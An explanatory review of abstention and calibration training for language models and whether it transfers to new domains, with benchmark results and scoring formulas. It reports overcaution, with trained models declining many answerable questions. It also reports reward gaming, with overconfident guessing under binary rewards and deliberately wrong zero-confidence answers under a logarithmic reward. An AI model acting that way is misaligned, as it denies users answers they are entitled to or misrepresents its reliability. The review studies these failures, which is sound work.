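# Transfer of abstention and calibration training to new domains, question types and tasks

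## What abstention and calibration training teaches, and what transfer would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Abstention training teaches a model to decline, such as by saying "I don't know", when it would probably be wrong. Calibration training teaches it to attach a confidence to each answer so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Developers mostly draw the training questions from a few public collections of trivia and exam questions, while users ask about a much wider range of subjects. Transfer means that the model still abstains appropriately, or its confidence still matches its accuracy, on questions unlike those used in training.

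In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the trivia collection TriviaQA to follow each answer with a confidence from 0 to 10. They then tested it on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Before the training, the model got about half of these right, and its confidence was almost no help in telling which half. Its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The trivia training raised it to 0.66. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.45 to 0.11. The training therefore improved the model's confidence on medical questions, but left it less reliable than on new trivia questions, where the AUROC was 0.86 and the ECE was 0.02.

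A developer can turn such a confidence into abstention by having the system decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold was chosen on trivia, the system will decline too often or too rarely in medicine when its confidence doesn't match its accuracy there as it did on trivia, so calibration training and abstention training both face the problem of transfer.

### What counts as not knowing

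*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer and places hedged or partial answers on the same scale. It lists three reasons to abstain: no one could answer the query, the model would probably answer it wrongly, or an answer would conflict with human values, for example by causing harm. Training in honesty about knowledge deals with the first two reasons, and safety training deals with harm.

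An unanswerable question has no correct answer as posed, because information is missing, a premise is false or the thing it asks about does not exist. An unknown question has a correct answer, but a particular model usually fails to give it. Researchers define "know" by behaviour here, so a model knows an answer if it reliably produces it. Which questions are unknown therefore depends on the model, and the proportion varies between datasets. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* that Llama-2-7b-chat knew 45% of their TriviaQA test questions but only 25% of those from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries.

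Some tests mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones that the model may get wrong. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that had been fine-tuned on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. Its tests included 1,373 medical questions with "don't know" among the options. Some of these describe fictional cases, for which "don't know" is the intended answer. The difference matters for transfer because the wording of an unanswerable question may reveal that it has no answer, while the wording of an ordinary medical question doesn't reveal whether a particular model will get it right.

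A model can fail at abstention by answering a question whose answer it does not know, usually wrongly, or by declining a question it would have answered correctly, which is over-abstention. A model that declines everything never makes a factual error, so a high refusal rate on unknown questions means little without the refusal rate on known ones.

For calibration, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use the standard definition. If *p* is the stated confidence, a calibrated model satisfies

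P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

A calibrated model should be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration alone does not make its confidence informative. In the medical case above, a model that stated 50% confidence for every MedQA question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

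### How developers make the training data

A developer can derive the labels from the model's own performance on questions with reference answers, so nobody needs to write the examples by hand. Cheng and colleagues describe how to do this in four steps.

1. Sample the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Grade them. A program checks whether the reference answer appears in the response. On TriviaQA this crude check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.
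3. Write the target. Where too few of the ten answers are correct, the target is a fixed refusal. Otherwise it is a correct answer that the model itself produced. For calibration training the developer attaches a confidence instead, for example the share of correct answers.
4. Fine-tune, that is, continue the model's training on these examples.

The cut-off in step 3 is a choice. Cheng and colleagues mostly required all ten answers to be correct, so a question that the model gets right nine times in ten was labelled for refusal. With a lower cut-off, the model answers more questions and makes more errors. Grading also leaves noise in the labels. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, describe much the same recipe as typical of current methods, and point out that a lucky guess makes an unknown question look known, while a formatting slip makes a known question look unknown.

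The training targets also differ. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) kept the reference answer in every example and appended "I am sure" if the original model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not. Lin and colleagues set the confidence for each question to the model's average accuracy on that type of question. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" may therefore get a low confidence because the model fails most two-digit multiplications. Training on such labels rewards a model for recognizing the type of question, though it may learn other things too.

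Step 4 can take several forms. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the target text, word by word. Cheng and colleagues found that SFT produced a cautious model. In 19% of all test cases, the model declined a question it knew the answer to.

Preference training, most often by direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For known questions, the correct answer is preferred over a refusal, and for unknown questions, a refusal is preferred over the model's wrong answer. Because these pairs directly penalize needless refusals, Cheng and colleagues' model answered 39% of all questions correctly, compared with 29% after SFT.

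In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces an answer, a program checks it, and training without fixed targets makes high-reward outputs more likely. Bani-Harouni and colleagues held the answers fixed and rewarded only the confidence. The reward was the logarithm of the stated probability if the answer was correct, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it was wrong. Stating 90% gives a reward of −0.11 when the answer is right and −2.30 when it is wrong. The average reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true chance of being correct.

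### What transfer has to cross

Use can differ from training in at least six ways.

| What changes | Example in training | Example in use |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Trivia | Medicine or law |
| Question type | One correct answer exists | Many answers exist, or none |
| Form of confidence report | A number from 0 to 10 | A "don't know" option, or words such as "fairly sure" |
| Answer length | A name or a date | A biography with dozens of claims |
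| Agent tasks | A single reply | A long job with search and other tools |
| Language | English | Swahili or Thai |

These shifts usually occur together. TriviaQA questions call for a short free-form answer and MedQA questions are multiple choice, so the medical case changed the format as well as the subject. Either change could explain a poor result there.

### Two hypotheses about what the training changes

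According to the self-knowledge hypothesis, a model's internal activations already contain a signal that differs between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. This signal has little influence on what the model writes about its own confidence until fine-tuning connects the two. If this is correct, the training should transfer widely, because the signal covers whatever the model learned in pretraining. A few examples should be enough to make the connection. Labels based on the model's own answers should work better than labels from a different model, and a model given a document containing the answer should become more confident without further training.

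According to the surface-cue hypothesis, fine-tuning teaches a model to associate refusal or low confidence with features of the training questions, such as long numbers, rare names or certain phrasings. The model would then do well on new questions from the same collection but perform closer to chance elsewhere. It would also tend to keep declining about as often as it did in training, which is too often on easier material and too rarely on harder material. Labels from another model of similar ability should work about as well as the model's own, since the cues are the same.

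A model might also learn to judge how hard a question is for language models in general, an ability that would carry over to new subjects without any knowledge of itself. Success in medicine after training on trivia is therefore evidence against reliance on narrow surface cues, but it does not establish self-knowledge. Distinguishing self-knowledge from a general sense of difficulty requires questions that one model gets right and a comparable model gets wrong.

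Poor calibration in a new subject also doesn't prove that nothing transferred. A model's confidence can be consistently too low and still rank right answers above wrong ones. This would happen if the model's internal signal carried over but the mapping from that signal to percentages did not.

### How the question arose

In 2022, Lin and colleagues tested whether calibration training transfers in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They trained it to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number. The multi-answer questions were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65%, against 21% in training. On that set, its confidences had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 34.1 for the best constant guess from the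 training data. It was still underconfident on these questions, a tendency carried over from training. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the constant guess (15.5 against 15.3).

Lin and colleagues tested the surface-cue explanation by fitting a simple statistical model to visible features such as the number of digits and the operation. It did worse than GPT-3 on both sets. The size of the gap on the multi-answer questions is unclear, because the simple model's error was 29.7 and the paper gives GPT-3's as 22.0 in the main results but 29.0 in this comparison. Better support for self-knowledge comes from a version without fine-tuning, in which fifty worked examples in the prompt brought GPT-3 close to the calibration of the fine-tuned model. Fifty examples cover very little of the range of problems, which suggests that they drew on an ability GPT-3 already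 had. However, all of these results come from elementary arithmetic.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer to more distant tasks. The researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter model at the AI company Anthropic to predict, before answering, the probability that it would answer correctly. They derived the labels from thirty sampled answers per question. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included the school mathematics problems.

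| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Every figure in the trivia-only column is above chance, so the model did not rely purely on a trivia-specific cue. Arithmetic is a lenient test because the length of the numbers reveals much of the difficulty. On the other new tasks, the model scored well below what direct training achieved. Calibration declined more than discrimination. The model was mostly underconfident on new tasks, and on story completion it gave low probabilities for almost every item.

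Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions reflect its own knowledge or only the general difficulty of the questions. They compared two models of the same size and roughly equal ability, pretrained on different data. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. The predictions do partly reflect what each model knows, but the effect is small, about six percentage points on average.

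A second result from the same work is more consistent with self-knowledge. The model predicted an 18% chance of correctly answering a question about an obscure rodeo hall of fame, and a 78% chance when the relevant Wikipedia article came before the question. Its training had included only questions without accompanying text. Extra text alone does not explain the increase, because on mathematics problems a hint for a different problem lowered the prediction.

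In 2023, R-Tuning claimed that refusing unknown questions is a "meta-skill" independent of any one task. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, where they ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than ordinarily fine-tuned models did. The models also refused between 87% and 99% of unanswerable questions, but this is weak evidence because a model that refused every question would score 100%. When the researchers trained on half the domains of a single dataset and tested on the other half, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes did better.

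Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusals learned on TriviaQA carried over to Natural Questions, where 70% of the fine-tuned model's responses were either correct answers or justified refusals, compared with 61% for a model only prompted to admit ignorance. But the model could answer so few of these questions that refusing all of them would have scored 75%. On TriviaQA, training on labels from other models instead of the model's own lowered the same score from 75% to 69% with one model's labels and 62% with another's. The self-knowledge hypothesis predicts such a drop, but the borrowed labels also contained more refusals, which could account for much of it.

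The contrary evidence is in an appendix to *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), which trained models to abstain on one dataset and tested them on another. The accuracy of their decisions to answer or abstain fell by as much as 33.8%. The paper proposed a rival method that needs no such training, which was a reason to look for failures. Wen and colleagues cited this result alongside R-Tuning's claim, noted that researchers disagree, and left open whether abstention can be a "meta-capability" that goes beyond particular tasks.

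An and Xu (2025) later retested R-Tuning in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on fill-in-the-blank questions about factual relations. On a 100-point score that balances answering known questions against declining unknown ones, the model got 79.0 on similar questions and 49.5 on TriviaQA. Its share of correct TriviaQA answers fell from 68% before training to 26%, mostly because it declined questions it could have answered. On science exam questions it scored 39.5. In a different paper, An and colleagues trained the same base model with R-Tuning on TriviaQA, and it scored 63.5 on the science questions. The two papers graded answers differently, but the size of the gap suggests that how well abstention transfers depends heavily on the training questions.

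## How to test for transfer

A test of transfer measures the same model before and after training, on questions that differ from the training data in a known way. It takes five steps.

1. Choose test sets that each differ from the training data in one respect.
2. Run the untrained model on every set and record which questions it gets right.
3. Train the model, then run it on the same questions with the same prompt.
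4. Report accuracy, the refusal rate on known questions and the refusal rate on unknown questions as separate figures.
5. If the model states a confidence, report its discrimination and its calibration, again separately and for each test set.

### Choosing the test sets

Training a model on TriviaQA and testing it on MedQA changes both the subject and the question format. The tester can separate the effects of these changes with two more sets of questions. Trivia questions left out of training and rewritten as multiple choice change only the format, while medical questions with short free-form answers change only the subject. The tester also needs trivia questions that were left out of training and kept in their original form. If the model does badly on those, the training failed and there was nothing to transfer.

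Difficulty tends to change with the subject and can't be held exactly constant, so it helps to include one test set that is easier for the untrained model than the training questions and one that is harder. Comparing the two will reveal a model that keeps declining as often as it did in training, because it will decline about equally often on both sets.

A test needs answerable questions that are similar to the unanswerable ones. If all the unanswerable questions were about the distant future and all the answerable ones were about geography, a model could tell them apart by topic. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Every question is labeled for whether a model should abstain, and most of the datasets also contain answerable questions with reference answers.

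The closest pairs come from existing tests of school and college mathematics and of graduate-level science. Each pair contains an original problem that gives some information before the final question, and a copy without that information. A model should answer the original and decline to answer the copy. For example, "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A set of medical questions has pairs of the same kind, in which the copy leaves out everything about the patient.

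Such pairs keep the subject the same, but the copy is shorter and often visibly incomplete, so a model can decline to answer it without detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

AbstentionBench uses another language model as a judge to decide whether a response counts as an abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included the label for whether the model should abstain, which could bias it in doubtful cases. Kirichenko and colleagues use the judge's verdicts to compute recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. They concentrate on recall because precision was high for most of the general-purpose models they tested. Concentrating on recall is unsafe for a model trained to abstain, because it may abstain far more often.

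A public benchmark is also no longer held out once its sources enter the training data. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline to answer and explain what information is missing. The model's training data draws on 12 of AbstentionBench's 20 datasets, so a high score on the full benchmark would be weak evidence of transfer.

### Scoring refusals

The untrained model's answers divide each test set into known and unknown questions. An and Xu sort the trained model's responses to these questions as follows.

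| | Trained model answers correctly | Trained model answers wrongly | Trained model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (untrained model was right) | N₁: correct answer kept | N₂: correct answer lost | N₃: over-abstention |
| Unknown (untrained model was wrong) | – | N₄: error remains | N₅: justified refusal |

They leave one cell empty, on the assumption that the trained model cannot correctly answer a question that the untrained model got wrong. In practice it sometimes will, if only by luck, and a tester should count those cases too. With that cell at zero, the rates are:

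Refusal rate on known questions = N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

Refusal rate on unknown questions = N₅ / (N₄ + N₅)

Accuracy = N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅)

Abstention has transferred to the extent that the model declines unknown questions more often than known ones. If training raises the abstention rate on both by similar amounts, the model has mostly become more reluctant to answer in general.

An and Xu also compute a score for answering, 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄), and one for abstaining, 2N₅ / (2N₅ + N₃ + N₄). Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The abstaining score can mislead on its own. After R-Tuning on fill-in-the-blank questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 86.4 out of 100 for abstaining on similar questions and 84.5 on Natural Questions. Judged by these scores alone, abstention seems to have transferred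 almost fully, but the model's accuracy on Natural Questions had fallen from 27.6% to 4.5%, and a model that declined every question there would have scored 84.0 for abstaining.

The same thing happened with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on science exam questions. Its abstention score was 51.4, close to the 51.5 it would have scored by refusing every question, and its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 14.6%. Any abstention score should therefore appear next to the score of a model that always refuses.

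Training can easily produce a model that declines almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports experiments with search agents, which look up information before replying. A model that went straight into reinforcement learning, with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing, declined 99.9% of the time. It would have looked nearly perfect on a test made up only of unanswerable questions.

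### DeclineCraft: abstention-trained models outside their own setting

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (*DECLINECRAFT*, 2026) tested whether models trained to abstain still do so appropriately under conditions their developers had not trained for. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, whose online wiki keeps a dated history of its pages. Models could use their own memory and five passages retrieved from the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 are about facts from pages created later, so the right response is to say that the information is missing. For example, one question is about how many armor points copper horse armor provides, but the March 2025 version covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

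A language model wrote both kinds of question by the same procedure, and a filter removed those with words such as "new" or "recently". To check whether phrasing still revealed which kind a question was, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the questions' words alone, after removing the names of items in the game. It reached an AUROC of 0.57, close to chance, so a model could gain little from phrasing. Other tests of abstention could use the same check, since it directly addresses the surface-cue hypothesis.

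Thakur and colleagues compared three abstention-trained models, each with the model it was trained from. Two were Trust-Align models of different sizes, which had learned through preference training to answer only from supplied documents. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained to abstain through reinforcement learning, without documents. The attempt rates marked "about" were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

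| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting model | 35.7% | about 98% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model | 57.0% | about 96% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |

Trust-Align 3B declined 56% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A test with only unanswerable questions would have missed this and made the model look like a clear success. Its training partly explains the refusals, because it was supposed to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if it could answer from memory. But the search missed the relevant passage for only 9% of the answerable questions, so missing passages can't explain most of the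 refusals.

Trust-Align 3B's refusals only loosely matched the questions it would have got wrong. The starting model scored 43.2% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, which implies about 57% on the rest. Other models scored 65.7% on the declined questions and 68.5% on all the answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average for them.

A tester should give the trained model and the starting model the same prompt, and should also try one that doesn't mention abstaining. Abstain-R1 tested its trained model with the prompt template from training, then gave the same template to the starting model. The template alone raised the starting model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%. Without this control, training would have appeared to add 52 points, 40 of which came from the prompt. The same problem arises whenever a test prompt repeats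 the training instruction to say "I don't know".

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models a single passage and a prompt from another benchmark that told them to answer only from the supplied text. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With the usual DeclineCraft prompt, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the three models along the trade-off between declining and answering, but not beyond it. They define that trade-off by the best combinations that other models achieved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. The conclusion fits Trust-Align well but is less complete for Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 correctly declined 12 percentage points more of the unanswerable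 questions than its starting model did under the same prompt, and attempted only about three points fewer of the answerable ones. Training did improve on the starting model, even if a larger model does as well without that training.

### Scoring confidence

Let *cᵢ* be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *N* is the number of answers.

To compute ECE, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. The gap in each bin is the difference between its accuracy and its average confidence, and ECE weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin, *nₘ*:

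ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC compares the confidence of a random correct answer, *c⁺*, with that of a random wrong one, *c⁻*:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × P(c⁺ = c⁻)

The second term gives half credit for ties, as in the definition in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026). Half credit matters because a model that writes its confidence as a round number produces many ties.

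Each measure has a limitation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that ECE depends on the choice of bins, and that AUROC stays the same if a model inflates every confidence by the same amount. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes, so you can't tell from a change in the score which of the two changed.

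An invented example shows how the measures can come apart. A model uses just two levels of confidence, each for half of the questions.

| Stated confidence | Correct in the training domain | Correct in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 10% |

With 100 questions at each confidence level, the model gives 120 correct and 80 wrong answers in the training domain, which makes 9,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, and the two tie in 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.8125. In the new domain, the model gives 80 correct and 120 wrong answers, which again makes 9,600 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 70 × 90 = 6,300 pairs, and the two tie in 70 × 30 + 10 × 90 = 3,000, so AUROC is still 0.8125.

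In the training domain, both confidence levels matched the accuracy exactly, so ECE was zero. The ranking of answers by confidence transferred to the new domain, but both levels are 0.2 too high there, so ECE is 0.2. The Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.19, an increase equal to the square of that 0.2 gap.

Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8. It answers half the questions in each domain, so its refusal rate doesn't reveal that the share of its answers that are wrong rises from 10% in the original domain to 30% in the new one. If users need 80% of answers to be right, the system should decline every question in the new domain, because even its most accurate group of answers is less than 80% correct.

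A lower threshold can fail as well. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong one loses a third of a point, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%. With its threshold at 0.25, the system answers every question. On average, the answers given with 0.3 confidence gain about 0.07 points each in the training domain but lose 0.2 points each in the new domain.

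This failure is fairly easy to repair. Enough graded answers from the new domain would show that both levels are about 0.2 too high, and subtracting 0.2 from each would bring ECE back to zero. This kind of adjustment wouldn't help if the ranking had failed.

### When confidence scores mislead

A model can achieve low ECE by stating low confidence in every answer. Suppose an untrained model gets 40% of the answers right in a new domain and states 0.9 confidence in every answer, for an ECE of 0.5. After training, it states 0.4 every time. ECE drops to zero, but AUROC is 0.5 before and after. Both *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) describe this problem, and *CALIBER* reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE for this reason. Here the Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the 0.19 of the overconfident model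 in the worked example, which has the same accuracy but tends to give its correct answers higher confidence. An easier test set would also expose the problem, because if the model still stated 0.4 while getting 80% right, its ECE would be 0.4.

Combining datasets can mislead in another way, by inflating AUROC. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 for every question in an easy set, where it gets 90% right, and 0.1 for every question in a hard set of the same size, where it gets 10% right. Within each set, the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the answers raises it to 0.90, because most pairs now compare a correct answer from the easy set with a wrong one from the hard set. The higher score reflects only the model's ability to tell the two sets apart. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) avoids this by calculating AUROC within each dataset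 and then averaging.

Even that average can hide a failure on one dataset. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) examines whether a model's confidence can indicate when it should look something up, using three confidence signals derived from the first token, or word fragment, of the model's output. AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.89 on MedQA and on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, but between 0.45 and 0.47 on the harder medical set MedXpertQA. Scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.46 would average 0.70, which looks like moderate success on all three. The researchers tried five ways of correcting the confidence on MedXpertQA. Reversing the ranking didn't help because it was already close to random, and a search over settings for one of the methods never got AUROC above 0.50.

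Scores also depend on what counts as the outcome. A model that samples its words can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in one particular answer from confidence that the model can answer the question, which they measure by its accuracy over many attempts. For a confidence attached to the question, they prove that

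average Brier score against single answers = Brier score against expected accuracy + average variance of correctness.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and states a confidence of 0.7. The squared-error penalty is zero when measured against the model's expected accuracy, but averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 when measured against single answers. So the single-answer score can worsen in a new domain just because the model's answers vary more there, even if its confidence is exactly right. The same randomness affects which questions are classed as known or unknown. Yang and colleagues found that questions a model got wrong on one attempt had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1. Sampling several answers per question, before and after training, reduces this noise.

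Finally, a model may state a useful confidence level but fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on mathematics, science and expert-level questions while raising the penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence and its calibration stayed about the same, but they failed to abstain even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. A test that counted only abstentions would have missed that the models' stated confidence could still help identify their likely errors. A developer could use that confidence by applying a threshold outside the model.

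## Choosing the training objective

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. A developer who wants a model to be honest about what it knows can have it imitate written refusals, show it pairs of responses with the better one marked, or score its own answers and confidences. All three methods can use the same questions and grading, but each requires the model to learn something different.

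### Imitation, preference pairs and scored rewards

Imitation can't teach a model whether a needless refusal is worse than a wrong answer, because its loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the target text. The labels also reflect what the model could answer before fine-tuning, so they go out of date if training changes that.

Preference pairs penalize needless refusals, but they still come from the earlier model and divide questions into two groups, so a question the model gets right one time in ten usually produces the same pair as one it never gets right.

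With a scored reward, each round of training grades the model's current answers, so the training signal stays up to date as the model changes. If the score also depends on the model's stated confidence, the model can learn how likely it is to be right, not just whether that likelihood is above or below a cut-off.

Outside their training data, models trained with R-Tuning (imitation) or Trust-Align (preference pairs) declined too many questions they could have answered, while training with Bani-Harouni and colleagues' reward improved the calibration of confidence on medical questions. These experiments used different models, data and measures, so their results don't show which objective is best.

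*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compared imitation with rewards by training the same model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics both ways and testing it on eight sets of general questions. On the general questions, imitating confidence labels cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less confident overall, which helped calibration, but it got worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A reward for calibrated confidence cut ECE only to 0.31 but raised AUROC to 0.69. On mathematics, imitation had raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80, so testing only on mathematics would have missed the decline. The experiment had no preference-trained model.

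### Why a correct-or-not reward favors guessing

Standard RLVR gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average by answering and nothing by declining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of success is better than "I don't know". The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does nothing to correct overconfidence.

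Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the plain reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The trained model stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it answered 12% correctly and had an ECE of 0.88.

One remedy is to give *c* points for declining, with *c* between 0 and 1. Answering then pays only if *p* is greater than *c*. A penalty for errors works in the same way. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), the average reward for answering is

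*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

Either version teaches the model only whether its chance of being correct is above one threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for declining, then told it never to decline and asked for a confidence instead. On six datasets outside the training domain, its AUROC was 0.59 and its ECE was 0.35. These results were better than plain RLVR's but much worse than those of a model trained to state confidence (0.68 and 0.21). However, the abstention-trained model had not been trained to state confidence.

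### A reward for correctness and confidence

The better model in that comparison came from reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyzes what it might have got wrong, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *z* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The first term is the plain reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right.

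| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average RLCR reward | Average plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 | 0.30 |

Under the plain reward, the two statements are equally good. Under RLCR, the overconfident one costs 0.36 points. In general the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

This reaches its maximum, *p*², when *q* equals *p*. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

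Some scoring rules lack that second property. If the logarithmic score that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used replaced the Brier score, a model with a 30% chance of being right that honestly stated 0.3 would earn −0.31 on average. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer with zero confidence, it would earn exactly 0. A deliberately wrong answer would earn more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success was below about 65%.

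The logarithmic penalty causes trouble because it has no upper limit. A model that states 1% confidence and is right loses 4.6 points, far more than the one point it gains for correctness. The Brier penalty in the same case is 0.98, so a correct answer still gains points overall. Damani and colleagues prove the general condition for avoiding the problem: at any confidence, the penalty after a correct answer may exceed the penalty after a wrong one by no more than the points for correctness. A developer can always meet this condition with a bounded rule by giving enough points for correctness, but no finite number is enough with the logarithmic score.

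Training with the logarithmic score collapsed in a small game in which the model had to predict the next draw from five options with unknown odds. The model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its ECE was a perfect 0.00 but its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34% and ECE was 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy on the training task, against 62.1% for the Brier version, and the two had equal ECE elsewhere. Training did collapse on ordinary questions when a reward for calibration alone applied to the whole response. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the answers fixed, so the model could not gain by giving a bad one.

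### How far RLCR carried

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. One comparison method trained a separate classifier of the same size to predict whether the plain RLVR model's answers were correct.

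| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Six others: accuracy | Six others: AUROC | Six others: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Plain RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The ranking carried over almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 elsewhere. Calibration carried over only in part. RLCR's ECE elsewhere was 0.21, which is half the base model's but seven times RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA.

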